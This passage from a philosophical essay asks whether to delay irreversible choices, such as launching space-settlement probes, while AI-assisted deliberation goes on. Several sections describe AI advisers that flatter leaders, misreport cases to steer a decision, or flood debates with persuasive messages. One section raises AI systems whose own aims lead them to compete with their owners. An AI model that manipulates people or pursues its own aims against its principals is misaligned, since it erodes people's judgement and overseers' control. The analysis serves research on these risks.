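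In the earlier example of a civilisation deciding whether to launch its probes, faster thinking reduces the loss from waiting, but doesn't by itself make the verdict more accurate. If the loss falls from 10 to 1, deliberation has to be right only 61% of the time, rather than 70%, to justify the delay.

### Learning and becoming

Torges thinks the short estimates don't distinguish learning from becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about questions that have a factual answer, while becoming means changing what one values and how one decides.

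He expects AI to speed up learning enormously, except on questions where there is little evidence left to find, such as whether the universe is a simulation. People wouldn't have to understand the results, since they could defer to AI as they already defer to experts. He expects this habit to spread quickly, because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred early would do better than those who held out. The main resistance would come from groups who dislike what the AI finds.

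Becoming is much harder to speed up, in his view, because at least some questions about values have no answer to discover. People have to decide these questions, and they learn how to decide partly by living. He thinks this takes something like a human lifetime, and arguably several generations.

The two activities are harder to separate than this suggests. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Carlsmith (2021) describes a man who dotes on a puppy that is really a simple robot with no feelings. A single sentence from an AI could correct him. Another man in Carlsmith's examples is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the money could save several lives. He has the relevant facts, but he might want something else if he met the people he could save.

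That second change is a case of becoming, and it might take a week. People's values sometimes shift within months when they have a child or lose their religion, and billions of people can go through such changes at the same time. So Torges's argument seems to support taking years or decades rather than months. It supports taking ten thousand years only if each generation has to build on changes in the one before.

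### Being told where reflection ends

Torges imagines an AI that scans a man's brain, simulates wiser versions of him and reports what they want. The AI might report that, with more reflection, the man would want to maximise a particular crystal structure, see the world as already perfect, give up his desire for revenge, or accept a moral truth that requires replacing everything he loves with supercomputers full of blissful minds.

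Even if any of these reports were accurate, the man would still not want what it described. Torges argues that the process of reflecting is what changes a person's values, and the man hasn't been through it. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which people cannot fully grasp until they have had them. He also suggests that the simulated thinkers are different people, so obeying them would be like letting a friend make all one's decisions.

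Torges seems right about what the man wants, but people can act on a report without sharing the values it describes. A heavy drinker who learns that she would not miss alcohol after a sober year still wants a drink tonight, but she may book a place at a clinic because she already wants to do what her sober self would approve of. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly distinguish people who want to do particular things they believe are good from those who also want to do whatever turns out to be good. The second group has a reason to listen to such a report. Torges can answer that they still have to choose which future self to trust. That choice is fairly easy for the drinker and very hard for the man with the crystals.

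The reflection could also take less time. An AI could search the simulations for the few arguments and experiences that changed the man most and offer him only those, though it would be hard to tell this from manipulation. Or a person might become a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster, and so live through a thousand years of reflection in one. This would avoid Torges's objection if the person regarded the digital mind as herself. But it brings back Stocker's problem, since people would have to alter themselves drastically before deciding whether doing so was wise.

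### Forecasts that people hear

Torges also considers an AI that simply forecasts what someone will decide. Hearing the forecast can affect the decision, so the forecast has to remain true after the person hears it.

Suppose she can choose only X or Y. If she always does the opposite of what the AI forecasts, no forecast it gives her can be true. If she always does what it forecasts, either forecast would come true, so the AI makes the decision by picking one. If she chooses X whichever forecast she hears, either she was going to choose X anyway, in which case Torges thinks the forecast hasn't helped her decide, or hearing it pushed her into X without any reflection. He concludes that forecasts cannot meaningfully speed up her reflection.

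That is too strong for a woman who would have chosen X anyway. If she would have taken a year to choose it, an accurate forecast could save her that year, though she would miss whatever understanding the year would have brought. The argument also covers only forecasts of what she will actually do. A report of what she would choose after a thousand years of thinking, if she never heard the report, can be true whatever she does next. Torges has to rely on his earlier argument against reports of that kind, which is that the answer would not change her values.

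Researchers could test an AI's reports of what people would conclude after long reflection. The AI could forecast how a thousand volunteers would answer a set of moral questions after a year of study, and researchers would keep the forecasts sealed until the year was over. Accurate forecasts would justify some trust in reports about one year of reflection, but not much in reports about a thousand years.

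### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, part of moral reflection is learning these truths, and AI might do that part quickly. Torges accepts this but points out that someone could learn a moral truth and not care about it. Learning would be enough only if understanding a moral truth gave people an overwhelming motive to act on it, which few views of morality imply. On other views, people must also want to do what is right, and they may find the truth alien or abhorrent.

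The gap in motivation may matter less for governments than for individuals. Ministers often comply with court rulings they dislike. Similarly, a society that had committed itself to acting on moral discoveries could do so even if many of its members felt no motivation to.

It would be hard to know whether an AI had found the moral truth, because a shocking discovery and a serious malfunction could look the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and that this trust might extend to more controversial questions. A moral realist has some reason to accept that, since careful reasoning tends to help in many fields. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts has much less reason, because there would be nothing for the AI to be accurate about. Even someone sympathetic to moral realism may want humans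 to make the judgement, as MacAskill did in 2018.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea that an AI could work out where humanity's reflection would lead is more than twenty years old. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

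Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence find out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. People would not have to wait thousands of years for this moral growth, because the AI would model it.

He described three things that could go wrong with an extrapolation:

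- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard it. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

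Torges's four reports differ in how far they are from what a person could come to understand. The man who wants revenge might see the point of giving it up after a few conversations, while the crystal structure could remain baffling forever. A person can reasonably accept a report they could come to understand and refuse one they never could.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the more distant our future selves are from us, the less weight their advice should carry, and that recommendations should lose weight faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Before finishing the paper, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's first instructions,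 because they could make those instructions too hard to improve. The rules still suit a civilisation trying to avoid irreversible mistakes, because it can usually follow a mistaken warning for a while and change its mind later.

Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. But a judge who blocked whatever shocks people today would block some moral progress. An American in 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been appalled, and Yudkowsky thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Without a judge, though, nobody could catch a disaster that the AI had failed to recognise.

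### Does one way of reflecting have authority?

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith questioned whether any such extrapolation could settle what a person should value. In most fields, people can judge a method by its results. Someone is good at telling the time, for example, if their answers match the actual time. But if a person's values are whatever an ideal process of reflection would produce, there is no separate answer to compare the result with.

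Carlsmith imagined "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which perform a computation that he cannot explain and that is probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something wonderful, or his values may no longer resemble Carlsmith's.

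A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing beforehand but would call it insight after reading the novel, so somebody has to decide whether the ideal process of reflection includes reading it.

Carlsmith examined three ways to choose a process of reflection. The first is to pick one on its merits, such as giving the person all the relevant information. But information doesn't show how to settle a conflict between two things he values for their own sake, and the order in which he learns things may affect what he concludes. The second is to follow his present views about how to reflect, but he may be torn about those too, and he would have no way to find out if they were mistaken. The third is to use whichever process he would choose after reflecting. This is circular, and a brainwashed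 person may well endorse the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky's proposal is circular in this way, since he wanted people's wishes extrapolated in the way they would wish. He hoped that a decent starting process could find a better one and replace itself. He didn't mind if different starting processes led to different results, as long as each result was nice. But people who disagree about values will also disagree about which results are nice.

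Carlsmith concluded that people should treat their idealised selves as possible advisers and still make their own choices. He thought some choices would still be mistakes, such as devoting everything to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would make them. An AI could therefore help to rule out many futures even if no process of reflection has the authority to pick the best one.

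### Would reflection bring people together?

It would matter less which process people used if every process led to the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted this in Forethought's essay on convergence. They asked whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to promote it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably do so.

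People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence of shared values, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement could end once people can design lives for more specific purposes. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be one unbroken state of bliss with few preferences. Someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want could see that as a disaster.

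Outside pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in directions five degrees apart will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. By this analogy, people seem to agree because they have hardly begun to reflect. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If some arguments convince nearly everyone who understands them, people who start with very different views could still end up agreeing.

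Moorhouse and MacAskill question whether past moral progress is evidence that such arguments exist, since people with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause is guaranteed to continue after superintelligence. Many groups also gained rights by demanding them. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot demand rights, nor would digital minds if developers built them never to complain.

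Advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, which should remove most factual and logical errors. But people would still differ in their starting values and in how they choose to reflect, and different AI advisers could push them further apart. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that even people who agree that only pleasure matters can disagree about which experience is best. It considers it unlikely that people's views would converge enough to produce a near-best future if there are no moral facts.

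MacAskill and Moorhouse are still somewhat hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that humanity, if it survived, could expect to achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. He and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to converge in their moral views and then trade with the rest. Bargaining requires much less agreement than settling on a shared moral theory, and AI could help people work out what they are willing to trade.

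### Which arguments are better?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised a more basic difficulty in January 2026. MacAskill had hoped that better arguments would win over time, and Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He also thought that the vast majority lack both the raw mental capacity and the reasonable philosophical tradition needed to reflect well. He expected AI to make matters worse, or at least not to improve them enough.

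Dai thought a solution would probably need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people should do it. Someone would have to find the right way to deliberate about values and make the case so convincing that everyone accepted it. According to Dai, another problem is that people take up moral views partly to gain status, and they seldom discuss this because admitting it would lower their status.

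AI could supply some of the missing mental capacity, but it also has to acquire a way of doing philosophy, and people who reject that way will have little reason to trust its conclusions. If Carlsmith is right, there may also be no uniquely correct method for humans or AI to discover. People could still choose a method together, much as they agree on rules for elections.

Dai's standard of universal agreement is stricter than some decisions require. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a nationalist could each support a treaty to leave other galaxies alone for fifty years, for different reasons and without agreeing on how to do philosophy. His objection is much stronger against a plan to wait until the best argument has been identified, because somebody would have to decide which argument that was.

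### How far to defer to AI advisers

People will probably have to decide how much to rely on AI long before philosophers settle these questions. Torges argues that handing a decision to AI doesn't avoid the problem, since a person still has to choose which AI to use. One might serve her present values, another the values she would reach after reflection, and a third the moral facts, if there are any. He is comfortable deferring to AI on factual questions once it has proved reliable. On questions of value, he thinks deferring would give control of the whole future to versions of ourselves who might seem extremely alien after thousands of years of reflection, while the people who deferred would have to live in the result.

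This last worry depends on which decisions people hand over. They could keep the Earth as they like it and leave decisions about galaxies that nobody alive will visit to a longer reflection run by AI. But they would still be making an irreversible choice for whoever might live there.

Torges would rather have AI act as a mentor, coach or friend, who can encourage and warn people but leaves the choice to them. This makes the adviser's character very important. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers could build advisers that flatter politicians and serve their narrow interests, or advisers that question their assumptions and refuse to help with antisocial plans. They want developers to work early on standards for how advisers behave. They also note that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty, and might follow superintelligent advice only when they like it. A leader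 who did that could appear to defer to AI without learning anything from it.

They suggest an international agreement, at least a temporary one, not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people have time to deliberate with the help of superintelligence. If the deliberation took only a few months, there would be little danger of a later generation abandoning it. But political terms usually last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months, so the decision would rest with whoever was in office when superintelligence arrived.

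## The objection that deliberation is a contest of influence

An agreement not to launch settlement probes would stop people from competing for other stars by getting there first. They could still compete over what the deliberation concludes. A company that builds spacecraft would want it to end in favour of settlement, a government that had fallen behind in space might want it never to end, and both could afford capable AI to help them argue. The objection runs as follows:

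1. The outcome of the deliberation is worth controlling, because people will act on it in ways that nobody can undo.
2. People learn from one another by talking, and they also manipulate one another by talking.
3. AI makes persuasion stronger.
4. A pause closes off other ways of competing, so people who want to control the outcome will put more effort into the discussion.
5. The outcome will therefore depend on who has the most influence, and not on which view is best.

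Persuasion here means using communication to change what people believe or want, whether by good means or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and researchers have begun to measure the effect in the third. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of pause. Persuaders have fairly few ways to influence the outcome of a safety pause that ends when a system passes a technical test, though they can lobby over the choice of test. They have many more ways to influence the outcome of a decision pause that ends in a vote.

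The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that influence and good judgement don't go together. In a trial, both lawyers try to win, and many legal systems rely on that to bring out the facts. If better arguments usually persuade more people, more effort at persuasion could improve the result.

### A distorted process, or no neutral process at all

This objection can make either of two claims. The weak claim is that a fair way to deliberate exists, but influence through money, status and trickery distorts it. The strong claim is that there is no neutral process for influence to distort.

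Someone who accepts only the weak claim can look for remedies, such as limits on advertising. If the strong claim is right, each remedy is itself a move in the contest, since a limit on advertising helps whoever depends least on advertising.

Political theorists have argued about both claims since deliberative democracy became popular in the 1990s. Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions should come from reasoned discussion among free and equal citizens, not just from adding up votes. Sanders (1997), while admitting that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", objected that some people get a hearing more easily than others because of their race, sex or class, whatever the quality of their arguments. She and the philosopher Iris Marion Young also objected to discussions that admit only rational argument. As Scudder (2015) summarises their point, this restriction favours people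 who already hold power and excludes groups who make their case through emotion or rhetoric.

Young later wrote a dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The activist suspects that discussions which seem to follow the rules still favour the powerful, and would rather protest than negotiate with people who benefit from the present arrangement. Young also raised a subtler problem, which Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, calls cultural hegemony. Even a discussion that includes everyone can go wrong if all the participants share assumptions that suit the powerful, because nobody thinks to question those assumptions. A world convention on the ownership of space could include every country and still have this problem if all the delegates had prepared with the same two or three AI systems.

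Most of this supports the weak claim. Sanders and Young could describe a fairer discussion, for example one that gives weight to people's testimony about their own lives.

Deliberative democrats treat self-interest and unequal power as practical obstacles to an ideal discussion. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argued that the ideal is impossible in principle. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people can follow a rule together only if they already share a way of life. Two groups could agree on the sentence "everyone may speak freely" and still disagree about what counts as free speech, and a further rule to settle that would raise the same problem. She concluded that no procedure is free of ethical commitments, and that the particular ways of life that obstruct ideal discussion are also what make discussion possible. She also thought that ending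 a discussion always excludes some option, and that people should take responsibility for that instead of saying that reason required it.

Her main target was the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He described an "ideal speech situation" in which everyone has an equal chance to speak, anyone can challenge the topic or the rules, and only the better argument carries weight. Habermas never expected to see one and called it a "regulative idea", meaning a standard for judging real discussions. He also accepted much of what Sanders and Young say about inequality. *Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Fung, 2005) quotes him as writing that public debate can develop fully only among equal citizens who have thrown off class and exploitation. In the late *Interview with Jürgen Habermas* (Habermas, 2018), he stressed that what matters is whether the democratic process "as a whole is filtered through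 deliberation". A single meeting could then fall well short of the ideal without spoiling the result, as long as the press, courts and later elections could correct it.

Habermas also replies that anyone who argues seriously already assumes that reasons can settle something. Mouffe gave reasons for her view and presumably hoped they would convince people on their merits. That doesn't refute her, since the assumption might be false even if people can't avoid making it. But she also wanted forms of power that are "more compatible with democratic values", so she needed some way to tell better arrangements from worse ones. One process can be less manipulative than another even if neither is neutral.

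The strong claim makes it harder to calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, because if every standard of rightness belongs to one side, there is no single probability that deliberation gives the right verdict. Each side can still estimate how often the process would reach verdicts it would accept, and use that estimate to decide whether to join. Mouffe's view doesn't support acting quickly either. She regarded every consensus as the temporary result of someone's dominance and wanted societies to keep room for dissent. Someone who believes that has a strong reason not to settle other galaxies on the basis of any present consensus.

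### Decoupling deliberation from competition

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to keep competition from deciding the outcome of deliberation. He defined competition as efforts to gain wealth, power or adherents relative to others, such as building infrastructure, running political campaigns or fighting wars. He expected it to speed up as AI systems took it over, and feared that people would end up with whichever views spread most easily. He thought that pausing competition until people had finished deliberating was too uncertain to rely on. Such a pause would mean halting not only war but also any economic development that might later give someone an advantage.

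He suggested decoupling, which means making the outcome of deliberation independent of who is winning the competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an AI system that does what its owner intends. The systems make money, keep their owners safe and fight if they have to. Alice and Bob could add almost nothing to these efforts, so each is free to spend years working out what they want. Once they know, they tell their systems how to use the influence the systems have gained. If the systems protect them well enough, the competition has little effect on what either of them concludes.

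The scheme fails if the AI systems have aims of their own. Alice might then have to give power to such a system to keep up with Bob, and it might end up competing with her. Christiano therefore saw AI that does what its owner intends as only one step towards decoupling.

The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims uses the same principle without any AI.

Christiano thought his scheme breaks down over persuasion. Alice's system can guard her money without her help, but to learn from Bob or settle a disagreement with him, she has to listen to him. Bob can then leave things out, mislead her or play on her fears. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if Alice's AI is obedient, Bob can change what she intends instead of defeating the AI. Another reader worried that powerful persuasion could block deliberation altogether. If Alice can't tell whether Bob or his AI is speaking in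 good faith, she may stop listening. Small groups of people who trust one another could then still make progress, but they couldn't share it with anyone else.

The threat of manipulation also starts a new race, creating the sort of pressure that decoupling was supposed to remove. Whichever side becomes smarter first can manipulate the other, so both have a reason to hurry, even if each would rather change slowly. One side might hand over decisions to an AI that neither trusts.

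Christiano suggested some partial remedies. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready. But they couldn't learn from each other while apart, and either might become hostile in the meantime, which would make it hard to negotiate in good faith. They could instead agree not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, and a whole society could adopt similar norms. He thought they should do this early, before anyone suspects that someone is manipulating the agreement itself.

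He gave another reason to make agreements early. While neither side knows who will come out ahead, both would be willing to promise to treat the loser with respect. Once the result is clear, the winner has much less reason to make that promise. If the two sides can't settle the details in time, they could make a minimal agreement first, for example to avoid finding out who is winning until they have negotiated a better one.

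No rule limiting how the parties influence each other is neutral between them. A rule against buying political advertising hurts people with money to spend, and a rule against shouting hurts people whose views are most persuasive when shouted. These people have a motive to use their advantages while they can, to prevent such rules. Christiano expected the process to be messy and wished he had a better account of it.

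The norms also need a workable definition of manipulation. Courts apply similar definitions in cases of fraud and undue influence, but mainly where a victim can show a loss. A person whose values have changed may not feel any loss. In Carlsmith's example, an altruist reads a novel and becomes an egoist, and would then defend anyone accused of manipulating them.

Fung's answer to Young's activist was that people committed to deliberation need not rely on persuasion alone when others ignore its norms. He compared their position to civil disobedience and thought they should assume good faith until others show otherwise, exhaust reasonable efforts at persuasion, and then apply pressure in proportion to how badly the others have behaved. If a committee refuses to consider some proposals, for instance, they might publish its proceedings. The pressure should aim to bring people back to the discussion.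 However, Fung's approach depends on people noticing the violation, which is hard when the manipulation is skillful.

### Has competition kept people's thinking honest?

Decoupling has a drawback even if it works. Christiano described a community whose habits of thought are so bad that it reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. Today, people with more accurate views would outcompete it, but under perfect decoupling it would keep its full share of the universe and could devote that share to something nobody really likes.

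Wei Dai replied by asking whether this was true of nearly everyone. He suggested that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. In his account, modern standards of evidence came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or offered higher living standards. If competition ended, these standards might decay or drift at random, and he didn't think anyone knew how to prevent that. Larks's argument that a halt would damage reasoning is similar, but Dai's applies even if growth continues, as long as nobody's share depends on thinking well.

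One mechanism he offered is that people adopt views partly for status, so those views can drift as fashions in clothes do. Another is that new technology can disrupt old habits of thought without anyone intending it, as he thought cable news and social media had. He also asked what would motivate people to think and argue once AI assistants had taken over the pursuit of status and money.

Christiano saw this as a difference of degree. He thought competition would be useful for weeding out people who go wrong if they were few, and necessary for progress if nearly everyone would go wrong. He didn't see much evidence of the permanent decline that Dai feared, and noted that violence and insecure property seem to play an essential part in many scenarios where societies go backwards. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to find, but pointed to recent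 decline he had seen himself. Someone he had trusted with much of his money had expressed concern for Dai's life because Dai was about to get a COVID vaccine.

They also estimated the loss from bad deliberation. Dai thought it would very likely exceed half of all potential value. Christiano guessed about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about the hard ones. On his figures, competition would save about 5% of the future's value. That is a lot, but competition could still do more damage than that.

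The history supports Dai's argument less than it appears to, because war and trade mostly correct errors about the physical world rather than about ultimate values. Larks's argument has the same problem.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai asked why Christiano was so confident that they would eventually "snap out of" them. Christiano's main worry was that people might lock in a poor view before that happened, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. This worry supports postponing irreversible choices even without much faith in deliberation, because people who can still change their minds may recover from manipulation. Dai's pessimism weakens the argument, since waiting is of little use if people never recover.

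Christiano also suggested keeping some competition but choosing what form it takes. For example, countries could compete to be good places to live, which would put some pressure on bad ideas without a war.

### A biased adviser

The worked example assumed 60% confidence in the launch and 100 at stake either way. Acting now was worth 20, and waiting for perfect deliberation was worth 50. The example also treated honest mistakes as equally likely in both directions, but the mistakes a persuader causes all favor the same side.

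Suppose first that the civilisation follows an adviser who wants the launch. The adviser correctly approves every good launch but also passes off a share b of the bad ones as good. The civilisation gains 60 from the good launches, loses 40b from the bad ones and loses 10 by waiting, so waiting is worth

60 − 40b − 10 = 50 − 40b

This is better than acting now if b is below 0.75. Now suppose the adviser wants no launch, and blocks every bad launch along with a share s of the good ones. Waiting is then worth

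60(1 − s) − 10 = 50 − 60s

and s has to be below 0.5.

| Share of cases the adviser misreports | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who wants the launch | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Adviser who wants no launch | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 | −10 |

The adviser who wants no launch does more harm because there are more good cases to misreport than bad ones. At either threshold, the adviser is right 70% of the time overall, the same accuracy that unbiased deliberation needed. So bias is no worse than honest error at the same rate. But more study tends to reduce honest errors, whereas a persuader with more time and better tools may be able to misreport a larger share of cases.

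Higher stakes make waiting more attractive here too. If the outcomes were worth +1,000 and −1,000 and waiting still lost 10, waiting would be better than acting now for any b below 0.975 or any s below 0.65. But higher stakes also give persuaders more reason to spend money to influence the outcome, so b and s would probably rise.

A civilisation that knows about the bias can partly protect itself. If the adviser blocks more than two-thirds of good launches, a blocked launch is still more likely to be good than bad, and the civilisation should go ahead with it. Waiting is then worth 10, the value of acting now minus the loss from waiting.

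A clever adviser who wants to stop as many launches as possible would anticipate this. They would block all the bad launches and just under two-thirds of the good ones, so that obeying them remained barely worthwhile. They would then stop nearly 80% of all launches, though only 40% are bad, and waiting would be worth barely more than 10. An adviser who wants the launch can approve everything, because the civilisation already leans towards launching, and waiting is again worth 10. Either way, one skilled persuader who controls the evidence destroys practically all the value of waiting, even though the civilisation understands exactly what the persuader is doing.

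### When rival persuaders inform an audience

Deliberation may work much better with two persuaders than with one. In the example, one adviser wants everyone to know when a launch is good, and the other wants everyone to know when it is bad. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when persuaders can withhold facts but can't fake them, the whole truth comes out if, in every possible situation, at least one of them wants it known. Waiting would then be worth 50 again in the example.

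Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that competition can also have the opposite effect. They imagined two drug companies, each with a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better one only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either stay silent or reveal exactly which patients its own drug suits. The first company's share of all patients is then:

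| | Second company is silent | Second company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **First company is silent** | 25% | 40% |
| **First company reveals** | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal everything, because 34% each is better than 25% each.

The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would want to expose the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed more generally that competition is guaranteed never to leave the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want, if and only if each persuader alone can add any information that the group could have provided. They called such a setting "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell.

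Debates about superintelligence do not currently meet this condition, since each developer knows far more about its own systems than its rivals do. Outside evaluators with access to every company would bring the debates closer to meeting it. The condition is easier to meet for moral arguments, because anyone can make them, though a group with much better AI might find arguments that nobody else could.

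In another of their examples, two news organisations choose between publishing fast and checking their facts. If they care mostly about winning readers, both publish fast, and the public learns less. An embargo on early reports removes the advantage of speed, so competition does harm in fewer cases. It doesn't remove the harm completely, because one organisation may still leave the checking to the other. Postponing a decision could work like an embargo, since nobody would win by being first with a poor argument.

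The model also assumes that persuaders can't drown one another out. Its audience takes in every message without effort and draws the right conclusion, so the worst a persuader can do is say nothing. Someone with enough AI could flood a debate with millions of plausible messages, and real people would miss the few that mattered. This seems to me the wrong assumption about advanced persuasion, and much of the reassurance depends on it.

 

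In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could do well with several AI advisers if none of them shared that person's aims. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems built by rival drug companies. Each system aims to make patients better but also favours its own company's drugs. If all the companies take part, averaging the systems' aims cancels out these biases and leaves the doctor's own aim. The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's, though nobody has to know the weights.

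Under that condition, and if a single honest adviser could tell the user the best action, the user does nearly as well in any stable outcome as with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof is short:

1. In a stable outcome, no adviser would gain by switching to complete honesty.
2. If any one of them did switch, the user would learn the best action and take it, so the result would be the same whichever adviser it was.
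3. That result is therefore no better than the present one by any adviser's standard, and so no better by a weighted average of their standards.
4. The weighted average is close to the user's own standard, so the user must already be doing about as well as complete honesty would allow.

In the probe example, suppose one adviser gains 150 from any launch and the other loses 150. The first scores a good launch at 250 and a bad one at 50, so they always want to launch. The second scores them at −50 and −250, so they never want to. Their scores average 100 for a good launch and −100 for a bad one, which are the civilisation's own values, so two advisers with opposite biases can together serve it as well as one honest adviser. If both gained 150 from a launch, no weighting would cancel the bias, and both could keep quiet about the dangers. Having many advisers helps only if their biases differ,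 and AI companies that would all profit from settling space might share the same bias about whether to do it.

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable averages exist. They had 100 differently instructed AI evaluators judge 1,000 moral scenarios, and compared the judgments with those of a language model told to act like an ordinary person. The best weighted mixture of evaluators had about half the squared error of the best single evaluator. Mixtures also matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than single models did. In small simulated contests with up to six advisers, adding advisers generally improved the user's results.

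The theorem assumes that the user reasons correctly, that the advisers fix their behaviour in advance, and that the user has one set of values. The last assumption is a serious problem for a civilisation deliberating about its values. Persuaders in these models can change what the audience believes but not what it wants. If persuaders can change both, the audience's later satisfaction with the result may only show that the persuasion worked.

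One-sided argument can also work among people who want the right answer. *Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) models a group that decides by majority vote. Members speak up only when they disagree with the majority, and reveal only evidence for their current opinion, but they change sides if the evidence turns against them. If one dissenter speaks at a time and everyone updates before the next one speaks, the group reaches the same decision as if everyone had revealed all their evidence. This result requires that members start with different pieces of evidence, at least one of them has evenly balanced evidence, and there is some initial disagreement or no public evidence either way.

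If all the dissenters speak at once, the guarantee holds only for small groups, with at most four members whose evidence leans one way. In larger groups, a burst of evidence for one side can push opinion so far that the group settles on the wrong answer while useful evidence remains private. Slowing a debate down can therefore improve it even if nobody becomes less partisan. However, in the model nobody lies and every question has a correct answer.

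### Acting at once is also decided by influence

People who would profit from a launch can already lobby for it, advertise it and keep quiet about its dangers, and whoever has the rockets may not need to persuade anyone. The objection therefore also applies to immediate decisions, because the present distribution of power isn't neutral either.

Influence may already have affected the numbers in the example. Suppose campaigners have persuaded the civilisation to be 60% confident when the evidence supports only 40%. Acting now then seems to be worth 20 but is worth −20. Waiting and then following the adviser who wants the launch is worth 40 − 60b − 10, or 30 − 60b. That is better than acting now if b is below about 0.83, compared with 0.75 before. Waiting can therefore be better than acting now even with more bias, if the same people have already biased the immediate decision. But b has to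 be below 0.5 for waiting to be better than never launching.

The objection counts against delay only to the extent that waiting makes influence worse. It could, by giving persuaders more time and stronger AI. But waiting would also give their opponents more time to check claims, expose paid campaigns or agree on the norms that Christiano described. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether AI helps people detect manipulation as much as it helps them manipulate.

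Mistakenly waiting is also easier to correct than mistakenly launching. If persuaders talk a civilisation into waiting another year, their opponents can try again the next year, but if they talk it into launching, nobody can recall the probes. The calculation for the adviser who wants no launch therefore exaggerates the harm, because it treats every blocked launch as lost for good. Waiting loses this advantage if the people who keep winning the argument for delay also gain the power to silence those who want to end it.

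## What experiments show about AI, persuasion and group deliberation

In the worked example, waiting became worse than acting now once a biased adviser could misreport a large enough share of the cases. Nobody has measured that share for a decision like settling space, but researchers have measured how far a conversation with AI moves people's opinions, how long the change lasts, and how much a warning or a second advocate helps. Most of their experiments used chats of about ten minutes on ordinary political questions.

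### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the model moved people 9.4 points towards the position it was instructed to argue for, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

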